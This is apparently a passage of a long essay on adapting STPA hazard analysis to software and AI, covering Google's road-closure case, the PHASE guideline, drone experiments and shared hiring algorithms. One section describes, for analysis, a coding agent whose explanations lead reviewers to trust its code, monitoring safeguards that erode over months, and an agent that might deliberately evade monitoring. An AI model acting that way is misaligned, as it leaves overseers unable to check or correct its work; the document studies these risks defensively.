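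- Losses: loss of user trust (L1), loss of mission (L2), bad publicity (L3)
- Hazard: Google Maps is out of step with the supplier's closures [L1, L2, L3]
- Unsafe control action: the comparison program does not order a closure when the supplier lists one that is missing from the map [H1]

The supplier regularly sends a complete list of closures. The comparison program checks each new list against the previous one and orders changes to the map wherever they differ. Suppose the old list contains closures on I-95 and 14th Street, and the new one adds 25th Street. The program orders the new closure, but the order does not get through, perhaps because a web request fails and the retries run out. When the next list arrives, 25th Street is on both lists. The program finds no difference and never orders the closure again, so the map keeps routing drivers down a closed street.

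The program's process model was wrong because it treated the previous list as a record of what was on the map. In the new design, the program also receives feedback on which closures the map contains. Klein and colleagues stress that no component failed. This is slightly overstated, since a request has to fail before the problem starts, but such failures are routine and the original design could not recover from one.

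In Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Klein describes an analysis that found three flaws in an hour and a half with the developers, who then asked for another session. In the end, it found seven flaws and took about 27 hours of work, spread over five engineers. That total includes the fixes, which took little effort because the engineers only had to rewrite a design document.

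These are good results for little effort, but Google's engineers are describing their own work, and nobody spent the same 27 hours on an ordinary design review for comparison. Google's experience also goes beyond the published cases, as Klein and colleagues mention that Barroso has used STPA and its companion CAST on dozens of critical internal systems over five years.

There is little evidence from outside Google. A writer on the blog Entropic Thoughts applied STPA to the DNS management system behind an outage at Amazon Web Services (DNS turns internet names into addresses). The writer concluded that an analysis would have uncovered the problems beforehand, but that conclusion is easier to reach once the problems are known.

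### Shortening the analysis

Google's engineers adapted the method. Snover, a senior engineer there, calls the MIT approach absolutist. In Snover's view, it suits a nuclear plant or an aircraft carrier, where designers have to solve every problem, but "it doesn't really work for our world" of commercial software.

Klein says that teams at Google usually complete about 20% of an analysis. They rarely have time to finish, and by then they have usually found plenty to fix. In the road closure case, the team examined roughly a fifth of the control structure. The teams also use different criteria to choose what to fix. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, whereas Klein considers how many ways a scenario can come about and, more importantly, what it would cost to prevent. On Google's podcast, Klein describes the hope of removing 80% of the problems for 20% of the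 cost.

*STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes a short analysis of a programme that selects training material on generative AI for Google's staff, a subject closer to the handbook's fifth chapter. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, about 50 hours of work in total. Their control structure ran from the company's leaders through the team that selects the material to representatives in each division. Divisions were taking part unevenly, and the remedies included better status reports to the leaders and stronger support from them. Ram and Holthaus call the analysis accurate but "not exhaustive".

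STPA's four steps still apply, which supports the view that software needs no new ones. But a newcomer now has to decide which fifth of a system to examine and when to stop, and worked examples of the complete method don't show how. Ranking by the cost of prevention is also easier to defend when the company that saves the money would also suffer the loss.

### Teaching software engineers

Google's training is the closest thing to a test of whether examples are what engineers lack. It started in 2021 with a class of 40 employees, and Google then began offering sessions based on existing teaching material. According to Holthaus, a typical response to the Mars Polar Lander and similar stories was "I don't see how it applies to my pure software system". We would expect this response if the method were sound and the examples were wrong for the audience.

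The instructors first tried teaching control structures alone, in a two-day workshop. The seven participants each brought a different system, and the instructors struggled to learn enough about each one to give useful advice. Participants also found it hard to choose the right level of detail. A typical control structure at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, while the data flow diagrams that software engineers normally draw can have more than 100. The instructors then wrote a one-hour course for each step of STPA. Each course opened with an example from outside Google, followed by a real Google case. People praised the Google cases, and many said that the examples of missing feedback had changed how they approached design.

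When Google offered a three-day STPA workshop built around a real case, the places filled within days, but only about half of those who had registered turned up, which Holthaus attributes to the difficulty of setting aside three days. Those who came enjoyed the workshop, but most did not then try STPA on their own systems. The team has since added 30- and 60-minute tutorials to attract the most motivated people. It is also preparing recorded lessons in which trainees fill in templates for their own system, so that they have made a start before an expert joins them.

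Software examples therefore seem necessary to interest software engineers, but they were not enough to get many engineers to do an analysis. The reason may have nothing to do with software. Engineers at a car company might also enjoy a three-day course and then go back to their usual work, although a regulator or a customer is more likely to be waiting for their hazard analysis.

### Outages as a classroom exercise, and AI

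The missing examples have begun to appear. Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026) led an exercise on software outages at MIT's workshop on 23 March 2026. Their *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* lists four losses: revenue, brand trust, legal compliance, and injury or loss of life. The four hazards are that the service is unreachable, delivers outdated or inaccurate data, responds too slowly, or delivers data to "unauthorized entities". The last hazard leads to the loss of brand trust and legal compliance, and it fills a gap in the handbook, where none of the sample hazards leads to leaked data.

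The control loop consists of a site reliability engineer and a service. The engineer can order a rollback, which replaces the current version with the previous one, and receives feedback from error counts, the timeline of recent releases and customer complaints. A rollback is unsafe if, for instance, the older version has a security flaw. Failing to order one is unsafe if the current version is corrupting data or harming clients. Thomas and colleagues develop the case where clients are harmed into four classes of scenario.

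| What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|
| The engineer sees the errors but does not order a rollback | The organisation's culture favours rapid development over rolling back |
| Feedback does not show the harm | Monitoring relies on artificial test requests that miss the affected part of the service |
| The order does not reach the service | A freeze on all changes blocks it |
| The service receives the order but does not carry it out | The older version needs a database version that no longer exists |

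The exercise required no new steps, and an engineer could use much of it as a template for another online service. More material for general readers is coming in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026), which includes a chapter on safety engineering for software that uses Google as the example.

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) at Carnegie Mellon University has taken the same approach to AI. In a webcast on 29 April 2026, it introduced STPA as a way to analyse the safety and security of systems that include AI (SEI, 2026). The institute accepts that AI brings risks that traditional software does not, but the webcast's published outline covers design flaws, unsafe interactions and the standard method, and does not mention extra steps for AI.

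### From outages to diffuse harm

Most of the evidence from software concerns outages, which are convenient to analyse. Engineers can count errors and time responses, so they can agree that a service is down, and they find out quickly. Beyer and colleagues describe a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them, and an alert brought in the engineers. The company also owns the system, employs the analysts and can order the repair. Harm from a recommendation system that gradually misinforms some of its users may produce no errors and no alert, and the company may profit from it. Success with outages does not show that STPA can deal with this kind of harm.

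Defenders of STPA can reply that they never limited it to outages. Leveson and Thomas include lost reputation and leaked information in their definition of a loss, and Falzone and Treynor Sloss give privacy breaches as one reason Google wanted STPA. These harms are harder to assess than an outage, because stolen data can hurt people for years and a company may not know how much of its customers' trust it has lost. The rightsizer case also shows that engineers can overlook a dangerous state for weeks, and STPA has them look for that state before any loss occurs.

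This reply works well for leaks, because somebody decides in advance who may see the data, and an engineer can check each transfer against that decision. It works less well for reputation, which is the company's own loss, because harm to users damages it only if people discover the harm and blame the company.

The workshop exercise contains a small example of the remaining difficulty. Thomas and colleagues first describe one hazard as a service that delivers outdated or inaccurate data. When they derive the safety constraints, they reword this as "outdated, inaccurate, or misleading" data, yet the constraint itself only requires the data to be accurate and up to date. An engineer can check accuracy by comparing a road closure with the supplier's list, but the exercise offers no test for whether an accurate answer could still mislead the person who reads it.

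## The view that each step of STPA needs added instructions for AI

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon also keep STPA's four steps, but they think analysts working on AI need more instructions at each one. They published these instructions as PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems), a guideline for the product managers, engineers and researchers who build machine-learning products and may struggle with STPA's vocabulary. They recommend using it as a supplement to the handbook.

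Proponents of this view think the usual STPA guidance lacks familiar examples and will also lead analysts to consider too few kinds of loss, draw the system boundary in the wrong place and assume that the system's abilities stay fixed.

### The three cases behind PHASE

PHASE grew out of three case studies. One concerns a model that predicts late-onset sepsis, a serious infection, in preterm infants. The disease is hard to diagnose early because its symptoms resemble those of other conditions and laboratory tests are of limited help until it has progressed. A hospital in the Netherlands was running the model in the background for research, while doctors diagnosed without it. The lead author learned about the system from published articles and from two experts who helped build it.

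Another case is an artificial pancreas, which measures a diabetic patient's blood sugar and injects insulin. Researchers hope to tailor the dose to each patient through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions work best. The lead author analysed this system with two reinforcement-learning experts between February and August 2023, when the technology was still being researched.

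In the remaining case, Rismani and colleagues imagined a filmmaker using a text-to-image tool to draft a storyboard for a client. They gathered information from eight interviews and from workshops with 15 participants.

For each of the three cases, the researchers drew three system boundaries and one control diagram per boundary, for a total of nine diagrams. The lead author did the analyses and checked the hazards against the research literature and expert views, and the co-authors reviewed the results. The team then tried the guideline with students in a graduate course on the ethics of intelligent systems and at several workshops, and revised it in response to comments.

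This is a reasonable way to write a guideline but a weak way to test one. The students' comments could show whether the instructions made sense. Testing whether the instructions lead to better analyses would require comparing people who used PHASE with people who used only the handbook, and Rismani and colleagues report no such comparison.

### More kinds of loss

Step 1 changes the most. Rismani and colleagues sort losses into three classes. Safety-critical losses are the traditional ones, such as death, injury and property damage. Performance-related losses occur when a system works less well than people expect, loses someone money or harms their reputation. Sociotechnical losses are harms to individuals or groups that fit neither description, such as lost privacy. The table shows how they classified the losses in the three cases.

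| Class of loss | Sepsis model | Insulin pump | Storyboard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical | Death or injury of an infant | Death or injury of the patient | None |
| Performance-related | Time; the physician's reputation | Efficiency; money | Efficiency; quality; reputation |
| Sociotechnical | Patient privacy | Quality of life | Creativity; diversity; accessibility |

The analyst checks for each class in turn. To find sociotechnical losses, Rismani and colleagues suggest revisiting the stakeholders' values, checking regulatory requirements and consulting a taxonomy by Shelby and colleagues. Its five categories are representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harms. For example, an image tool that keeps drawing one ethnic group in servile roles would cause a representational harm, and a scoring system that unfairly denies people loans would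 cause an allocative one.

Leveson and Thomas already count anything that stakeholders find unacceptable as a loss, so none of this widens the definition. *E-LENS* (2025), which applies STPA to the ethics of AI systems, lists loss of fairness alongside loss of assets and reputation. PHASE adds guidance on where to look for losses. This could matter a good deal in practice, because a team of engineers may never have heard of representational harm and so would not think to list it.

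However, the classes do not show which losses matter most. Rismani and colleagues' examples of performance-related losses include user engagement and venture capital, which could appear on the same short list as a loss of justice.

### Boundaries around the work instead of the model

Developers choose the training data, the design and the tests, but have much less control over what a model learns. Rismani and colleagues therefore draw system boundaries around the work of developing and using a model, not around the model itself. The sepsis case has one boundary for collecting and processing data, one for building and evaluating the model, and one for using it in the clinic.

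The lead author found an easily missed hazard by looking at data processing separately. The training data may contain features that exist only because a doctor already suspected sepsis. A model trained on them could do well in tests by relying on signs of the doctor's suspicion, but be useless as an early warning.

The image tool's use is harder to delimit because people can do almost anything with it. If the boundary includes every possible use, nobody can tell which hazards are controllable within it. Rismani and colleagues instead drew the boundary around making and sharing one output, the storyboard and the video based on it. Within that boundary, the artist controls the prompts and decides what to publish.

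This follows the handbook's advice on boundaries, but a machine-learning team reading it could easily assume that the system is the model. Rismani and colleagues explain why it usually isn't, and they add that the choice of boundary should take into account how much information the analyst has and what regulations or company policies require the analysis to cover.

### Datasets, filters and learning agents in the control diagram

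In step 2, Rismani and colleagues add datasets, models, safety filters and learning agents to the possible controllers and controlled processes in a control diagram. In the diagram of the insulin system, a learning agent sets how much insulin the pump delivers and when. The agent receives the patient's blood sugar readings from a glucose monitor, and the patient controls nothing. In the data-processing diagram for the sepsis case, all the controllers are people, and they control data. A component's role can also depend on circumstances. For example, the sepsis alarm becomes a controller if the hospital requires doctors to follow it.

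The standard diagram can already show most of this. In an aviation example from Leveson and Thomas, the flight crew controls the aircraft's automation, which controls the physical systems. Analysts had also included model training in ordinary STPA diagrams before PHASE appeared in 2024. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a tool at the Aerospace Corporation, an American organisation that works on space systems. The tool uses language models to read managers' weekly reports and pick out risks that could affect several customers.

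In one of Crombie and Byrne's 13 control structures, the controlled process is the tuning of a model. The developer sets the tuning criteria and receives the training results as feedback, and the hazard is that the tool raises too many false alarms. They followed the standard four steps and derived more than 100 remedies from the analysis. PHASE's list of typical elements is still useful for newcomers, who might not think of drawing a dataset or a tuning process as something to be controlled.

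### Unsafe control actions and the threshold of an image filter

Rismani and colleagues themselves report that step 3 needed only "minimal modification". They keep the four types of unsafe control action and observe that the ones they found in AI systems fall into three groups:

- A controller malfunctions, as when the insulin pump does not release the required dose.
- Someone makes a poor design decision or misuses the system, as when a data team picks the wrong clinical variables for the sepsis model.
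- People fail to communicate or coordinate, as when developers get incomplete safety requirements or have no time to meet them before a launch.

They add that social context, and not only timing or sequence, often determines whether a command is unsafe. The image tool illustrates this. A public text-to-image product usually has one filter that screens prompts and another that screens the finished pictures. Each filter needs a threshold. If it is too strict, the filter blocks harmless requests, and if it is too lax, harmful pictures get through. A shortened and slightly reworded version of the analysis runs as follows:

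- Hazards: the system cannot generate an image (H2); the system generates an image with adult content (H3)
- Losses: H2 can lead to a loss of creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency or reputation, and H3 to a loss of diversity, accessibility, quality or reputation
- Unsafe control action: the product team sets a filter threshold that does not suit the product [H2, H3]
- Loss scenario: the team in charge of ethical and legal requirements has no time to update the thresholds, so the product keeps values chosen for a different use

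Moving the threshold to prevent one hazard makes the other more likely. The analysis reveals this conflict and identifies who must resolve it, but those people still have to choose the threshold.

In the text-to-image analyses, Rismani and colleagues also found a possible effect they had not seen described before. Filters based on English words could influence how vocabulary changes, presumably because users replace blocked words with new ones. This effect, if it is a harm, is diffuse, and a conventional accident investigation would not find it.

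By contrast, all 17 unsafe control actions for the working insulin pump concern too much or too little insulin, and Rismani and colleagues found none that related directly to a social or ethical risk. An ordinary STPA analysis would probably have produced much the same list. Social questions came up when the researchers moved the boundary to the design of the learning agent. A developer might train the agent in a simulation that leaves out some groups of patients, and the agent might then give those patients the wrong dose. So the choice of boundary in step 1 seems to have mattered more here than anything they added to step 3.

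Classing poor communication as an unsafe control action also blurs the handbook's distinction between unsafe control actions and their causes. Late safety requirements, for example, help explain why a developer chose a bad threshold, and Leveson and Thomas would leave such explanations to step 4. The classification works if the analyst draws the setting of requirements as a separate command, as the lead author did for the image tool.

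### Loss scenarios when capabilities change

Step 4 needed little change either, and Rismani and colleagues call the original process "highly effective". Most of their loss scenarios are familiar, such as dataset creators getting no feedback from the people who later train a model on the dataset, a doctor misunderstanding an alarm, or a glucose monitor breaking.

The added class covers capabilities that change through retraining, an update or wider use, so that the safeguards are no longer adequate. Suppose a new version of the image model can draw convincing pictures of real people, but the filter thresholds were set for an earlier version that couldn't. No component has failed, and the thresholds may have been right when the product team chose them. An analyst could describe this in standard terms as an outdated process model, since the team's understanding of the image model no longer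 matches what it can do. But the analyst would first have to think of the possibility, and the extra instruction makes that more likely.

### Limits on the size of an analysis

Rismani and colleagues give beginners some working limits, which are tighter than the handbook's.

| | PHASE | *STPA Handbook* |
|---|---|---|
| Losses | Usually 4 to 6, never more than 10 | No hard limit |
| Hazards | 2 to 6 to start with | Usually no more than 7 to 10 |
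| First control diagram | 3 or 4 controllers and controlled processes, with 4 or 5 control actions | At least one controller, one control action and one controlled process |

The analysis can still grow large because each boundary gets its own hazards. The sepsis case has five hazards for data processing, five for model development and three for clinical use. The total of 13 is more than Leveson and Thomas recommend for a whole system. The image tool has 47 unsafe control actions across its three boundaries. Rismani and colleagues say an analyst can usually find two to five loss scenarios for each one fairly easily, which would give 94 to 235 scenarios.

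The cap on losses has a different drawback, since someone has to decide which harms to leave out. Rismani and colleagues accept that PHASE cannot force an analyst to be thorough, but they argue that a written list at least lets other people see and challenge omissions.

### Helpful or necessary

Rismani and colleagues claim three additions to STPA: broader classes of loss, components whose roles depend on context, and scenarios for changing capabilities. They do not claim whole-system analysis of AI, which STPA already provides.

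Their own results suggest that these additions are helpful but not strictly necessary. For the image tool, they used the original STPA process without altering it to look for social and ethical risks. They still found that filters could exclude prompts common in marginalised communities, that artists from those communities might get worse pictures, and that rushed reviews could let harmful material into the training data. A careful analyst with good access to information can evidently find such risks with the handbook alone. PHASE may help less experienced analysts do the same, which would be valuable, but this supports it more as a teaching aid than as a change to the method.

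They have also changed how they describe their findings. An earlier abstract said that STPA's concepts and steps "readily apply" to AI with a few adaptations. The current abstract says that these "require targeted adaptations", although the three case studies are the same and the paper's conclusion still says that the steps apply readily.

### Limits that Rismani and colleagues concede

Some of the limits come from STPA itself. Its diagrams represent every relationship as control and feedback, so they capture little of how people make decisions together or influence one another. The results also depend on who does the analysis, since an analyst can include social factors in a PHASE diagram or just as easily leave them out. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare their lists. The original study did not do this, as one person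 led all three cases.

Three cases cannot represent all of AI, and Rismani and colleagues say none of theirs involved agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue goals with little supervision. They expect the diagrams to help with such systems too, by showing where people lack control. They also warn that PHASE takes time and expertise, and that companies without a reason to invest in safety are unlikely to adopt it.

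The guideline also stops at the list of loss scenarios and only sketches what comes next, because Rismani and colleagues place writing safety requirements outside its scope. In the road closure case at Google, the benefit came from redesigning the system after the analysts had found the flaw. A team that uses PHASE would have to go back to the handbook for the steps that follow the loss scenarios.

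### A much longer list of losses

Other researchers have adapted STPA to machine learning since 2025, and they disagree about which steps need attention. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, say STPA needs only "minor modifications" for everyday products that use machine learning. Like Rismani and colleagues, they want analysts to look beyond death and injury. But they don't limit the number of losses, and they use a language model to handle the volume.

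Their example is a chatbot that recommends hiking trails. With help from OpenAI's GPT-4o, they listed 20 stakeholders, including local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails, and 145 losses. They derived 1,159 hazards from these and merged the hazards into 50. Generating the hazards cost under two dollars.

A shorter analysis might have missed at least one of the 50 hazards, which is that the chatbot recommends trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Other hazards are weaker, such as the lack of a central dashboard for monitoring performance, which is a missing solution rather than a dangerous state. Hong and colleagues admit that an analysis on this scale can quickly become "unmanageable", and they took only three hazards forward to the next step.

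They also use step 2 differently. The chatbot had almost no safeguards, so a diagram of its existing controls would have been nearly empty. Instead, they collected 10 to 15 possible safeguards for each hazard they pursued, chose the most promising, and drew a control structure that included them. Applying steps 3 and 4 to this new design showed that nothing in their plan for a monitoring dashboard ensured that the operator would look at it regularly or keep paying attention after many false alarms. They therefore added automatic alerts, a procedure for eliminating false alarms, and a monthly check with the operator.

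STPA can begin before a design is finished, so this is mostly a change of emphasis. But it suits AI products that companies would otherwise release with few controls, and it supplies part of what PHASE leaves out after the loss scenarios.

### Experiments in place of a control diagram

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026), in *RL-STPA*, depart furthest from the standard method. They leave step 1 unchanged but argue that a control diagram does not work for an agent trained by reinforcement learning, because its decisions are spread across a neural network that nobody can divide into separate controllers. They divide the agent's mission into phases instead. In their example, a simulated drone delivers packages in a forest, and the phases are take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

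For each phase, the analyst lists unsafe actions under the usual four types, such as the drone not swerving hard enough to pass an obstacle at a safe distance. The analyst then looks for loss scenarios by experiment, adding disturbances such as wind or sensor noise and recording what the drone does. These experiments also produce failure rates, which ordinary STPA does not. The findings feed back into the agent's training, and the cycle repeats until the agent meets the safety criteria.

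In the obstacle-avoidance tests, the drone's success rate fell as the wind rose:

| Wind speed (metres per second) | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2.25 | 100% |
| 4.5 | 95% |
| 9 | 55% |
| 18 | 40% |

Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. The hazards they listed in step 1 justify more caution. At that wind speed the drone failed in one run out of 20. Even with a single tree and no wind, it sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which was one of those hazards. They planned further training in wind and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results of retraining to future work.

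They also concede that tests can miss rare cases, that a simulation may differ from the real world, and that linking failures to conditions does not fully explain the network's decisions.

The insulin case shows another way to deal with an opaque agent. Rismani and colleagues drew the whole agent as a single controller and examined its commands, its feedback and the people who designed it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) supports this approach, noting that STPA was designed for systems in which humans act as controllers. Analysts cannot inspect the inner workings of a pilot's brain either, and STPA still works for aircraft. The comparison is limited because, as the paper acknowledges, AI components differ from human ones in many important respects. Experiments like the drone tests could reveal some of those differences, and an analyst could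 use them in step 4 while keeping the control diagram.

### Recent analyses that keep the standard steps

Several recent projects apply STPA to generative AI without adding instructions to each step. Charnetzki and Pomales (2025) combine STPA with software for modelling systems, as part of work for the research organisation MITRE that supports the testing of generative AI at the US Department of Defense. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to carry out hazard analysis. The controllers in its analysis include the language model, the programs that check the model's output and the engineer on call.

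Applying the four types of unsafe control action to this tool identified hazards such as an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved. The paper describes these as hazards that classical STPA never raises, but they came from the four classical types, which supports Rismani and colleagues' finding that step 3 hardly needs to change.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) deals with the danger that people lose control of the most capable AI systems. One of its constraints requires safeguards to match or exceed "the actual capabilities and autonomy level" of the deployed model at all times. This addresses the same problem as PHASE's extra class of loss scenarios, but the analysts reached it in step 1, by inverting a hazard in the usual way. Stating it that early gives developers a requirement to meet before they release an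 update. To meet it, they also need a reliable way to find out what the updated model can do.

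## The view that control diagrams miss much of the harm AI does

Sceptics doubt that new examples or extra instructions will be enough, because they think the problem is the control diagram itself. They argue that much of the harm from AI comes from influence that nobody would call a command, or from decisions by many organisations that each look acceptable but together cause harm. The argument draws on several fields, and some of the people who make parts of it use STPA themselves.

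### Influence that is not a command

Rismani and colleagues concede that control diagrams are weak at representing joint decisions and social influence. An analyst can draw a hiring panel as a single controller, for example, but the diagram then leaves out how a confident member sways the others. Drawing the members separately doesn't help much, because none of them commands the rest.

Practitioners interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) had trouble with the same step when they considered STPA for machine learning. They thought a control diagram could show either a company's internal processes or the interactions between people and the product. Some found it hard to set a meaningful boundary around either, and asked how anyone could draw a control structure for ecological harm. One participant, however, liked that the diagram stopped the search for problems from "constantly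 overextending". These were first impressions, and the interviews left too little time for proper feedback on loss scenarios.

Some kinds of influence fit the diagram. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes a coding agent that submits each change with an explanation of its purpose. The human reviewer tends to check the code against the explanation instead of judging the code independently. An STPA analyst could draw the explanation as feedback and the reviewer's misplaced trust as a wrong process model. The objection is stronger when influence passes between equals or through a crowd, where nobody is the obvious controller.

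### Combinations of commands

In *Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat call STPA "essentially suitable to static monolithic systems". They applied it to a quarry where a fleet of driverless vehicles carries crushed rock from one crusher to another. A program called Fleet Control directs the vehicles, and a human operator can ask to take one over by remote control. If Fleet Control accepts the request, it orders the vehicle to switch to remote mode. Baumgart and Punnekkat went through the messages one at a time and found 15 unsafe control actions. In one, Fleet Control sends the order when nobody intended it, and the vehicle may then move with no controller connected.

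Baumgart and Punnekkat argue that this procedure cannot reveal dangers that involve several commands or a cascade of failures. Two machines might have conflicting data about the state of the site, or exchange messages that each look correct and still end up waiting for each other forever. They propose adding Petri nets, which are mathematical models of the states that interacting machines can reach.

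The claim that STPA cannot handle combinations of states is too strong. Thomas's analysis of the steam valve covered sixteen combinations of plant conditions, and Google's engineers found a case where a program's record of a street differed from the map's. But the number of combinations grows quickly. If each of ten vehicles can be in one of three modes, the fleet has 59,049 possible states, far too many for a team to discuss one by one. Petri nets are a sensible supplement for the quarry, because its operator knows which machines are on the site and how they communicate.

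### Drift without a failure

Critics in resilience engineering go further. The field studies how people keep complex systems working by adjusting to conditions. Hollnagel, one of its leading figures, calls a system intractable if it is hard to understand and changes before anyone can finish describing it, and gives financial markets as an example. For such systems, Hollnagel proposes the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which starts from activities and the ordinary variation in how people and machines carry them out.

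A FRAM analyst lists the activities and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, time limits and whatever regulates it. The analyst then links activities wherever the output of one serves as an aspect of another. Finally, the analyst asks what happens when several activities vary at once, each within its acceptable range.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* applies FRAM and STPA to an imagined AI company whose programmers use a coding agent. In the FRAM model, one activity sets the rules for the programmers' work, the agent's work, code review and monitoring. Over several months, exceptions to the permission rules accumulate. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the number of code changes grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all respond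 to the same pressures and weaken control. Safeguards meant to back each other up begin to let the same problems through.

The same analysis describes a slower effect. The agent writes more and more of the company's code, tests and documentation, and this material becomes the standard for judging the agent's later work. Any systematic bias in the agent then gets into the tests that should catch it.

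The analysts state three limits to these findings. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the analysts had only public documents. It also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not suit an agent that deliberately evades monitoring. Finally, it assumes that technology varies little, which is untrue of AI agents, so the analysts had to set that assumption aside.

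Leveson rejects Hollnagel's approach altogether. Leveson sees FRAM as a way to write a specification, with no method for deriving the system's properties from it. The adjustments that interest Hollnagel sound to Leveson like ordinary feedback control. Leveson also denies that engineered systems are intractable, arguing that nobody could build a car or an aircraft without understanding how it works.

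This last argument is weaker for AI because developers build large models without being able to say in detail what the models have learned, a point Rismani and colleagues heard from the people they consulted. Leveson's complaint about method is stronger. The analysts of the coding agent had a clear question to ask of their diagram, but they answered it using judgement and suggestions from a language model, and later discarded some of their initial patterns. They recommend FRAM as a step after STPA, which suggests they don't think it can replace STPA.

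### Ten employers and one model

The drifting safeguards belong to one company, which could in principle notice their shared weakness, but unrelated companies can share a weakness too. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, and each employer's screening program has a 0.3 probability of wrongly rejecting them. If the errors are independent, the probability that all ten reject this person is 0.3^10, or about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same error each time, the probability is 0.3.

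The cases in between depend on how many independent models the employers use. The table assumes that employers with the same model always reach the same decision.

| Independent models among the ten employers | Qualified applicants rejected by all ten, per million |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 5 | 2,430 |
| 2 | 90,000 |
| 1 | 300,000 |

In every row, every employer has the same error rate and applicants average three wrongful rejections out of ten. The rows differ only in how those errors are distributed among applicants, which no employer can see from its own records.

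An STPA analysis at one employer would find part of the problem. The analyst would easily identify "the screening program rejects a qualified applicant" as an unsafe control action and, because STPA assumes a worst-case environment, should consider that every other employer may have rejected the applicant too. But the analyst would write the same entry for each row of the table, so the employer wouldn't learn from it that buying the most popular model makes the worst case 50,000 times as likely as it would be with ten independent models.

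A vendor that supplies all ten employers is better placed, since it knows who its customers are. That advantage disappears if the employers buy from ten different vendors whose products are built from the same training data or the same underlying model. Each vendor then supplies only one of the employers and has no reason to suspect that its product makes the same errors as the others.

Something like the extreme case has happened. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) retells a story from a book by O'Neil in which one employer after another rejected a job applicant named Kyle Behm. Behm eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which seems to have marked him down because of a mental health condition. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) explains that employers end up sharing tools because few have the resources to build their own, and that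 even federal agencies use the same résumé-screening service.

Researchers have also tested how far shared components lead to shared errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) defines outcome homogenisation as the extent to which the same people get bad results from every decision-maker. On standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation, and the effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, and depended heavily on how developers adapted them. Employers who share a component may therefore fall anywhere between the top and bottom rows of the table.

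### Whether shared algorithms exclude more people

Hedden and Raghavan think critics have exaggerated the danger of employers sharing a hiring algorithm. Their main point is that the number of jobs limits how many people can be hired. If there are 100 candidates and 90 vacancies, ten people will be left without work whether the employers use one algorithm or ninety, though sharing one changes who those ten are. Rejection by one employer also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first employer hires its favourite, the runner-up may top the next employer's list.

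Using separate algorithms also doesn't guarantee that everyone eventually gets hired. In an adapted version of their example, one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A, with one job at each. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is still out of work even though neither firm ever ranked B last.

This is a good answer to the claim that shared algorithms cause unemployment. It also shows that the table is based on the assumption that every employer has room for everyone who passes its screening. That assumption is more realistic for some other decisions, such as lending, where a bank may be willing to lend to anyone who meets its standard. Hedden and Raghavan accept that, with a fixed standard, people are more likely to succeed somewhere if the algorithms differ.

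They also find one objection to shared algorithms more compelling, that sharing can make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove this with a model of two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a more accurate one available to both. The shared algorithm can be the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, but the two people hired can still be better on average if both firms use their own, because an independent second opinion adds information that a copy of the first would not.

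In this model, a firm that analysed its own hiring would correctly conclude that the shared algorithm was an improvement. The loss appears only when someone looks at both firms together. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that combining many different algorithms into one might avoid the loss, though they are unsure whether this is practical.

### The reply from air traffic control

Defenders of STPA can answer that systems theory was developed for this kind of problem. Leveson and Thomas ask readers to imagine an airspace where each airline may optimise its own schedule and fly at any time by any route. Chaos might follow if everyone tried to land at Chicago, New York or Heathrow at 5 pm. No airline could solve this problem alone, even though none had made a mistake. It takes a controller above the airlines, so air traffic control keeps aircraft apart and manages traffic for the system as a whole,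 even if some flights do not get their best route.

For the ten employers, the analyst would accordingly move the boundary outwards, from one company to the hiring market. A rough analysis, invented here as an illustration, might read:

- Loss: qualified people lose access to work (L1)
- Hazard: the hiring market shuts out qualified applicants through a shared error [L1]
- Unsafe control action: the regulator does not order a correction when most employers rely on the same faulty model [H1]
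- Loss scenario: employers do not report which model they use, so the regulator believes that they decide independently

Control diagrams can represent harm across many organisations. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, for example, examines the approval and withdrawal of the painkiller Vioxx as a failure of a whole sociotechnical system rather than of a single company, so the strong claim that the diagrams cannot do this is wrong. The sceptics' better claim is that an analyst who works for one of those organisations has little reason to draw the larger diagram.

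Snover, the Google engineer who calls the MIT approach absolutist, makes the defenders' case differently. In a post summarised by the Berkman Klein Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, Snover argues that people who speak of "AI safety" treat AI as a system when it is only a component of one. This point is useful to a company with an unreliable model, but it doesn't help much with the ten employers, since each may already treat the model as one component of a sensible hiring process.

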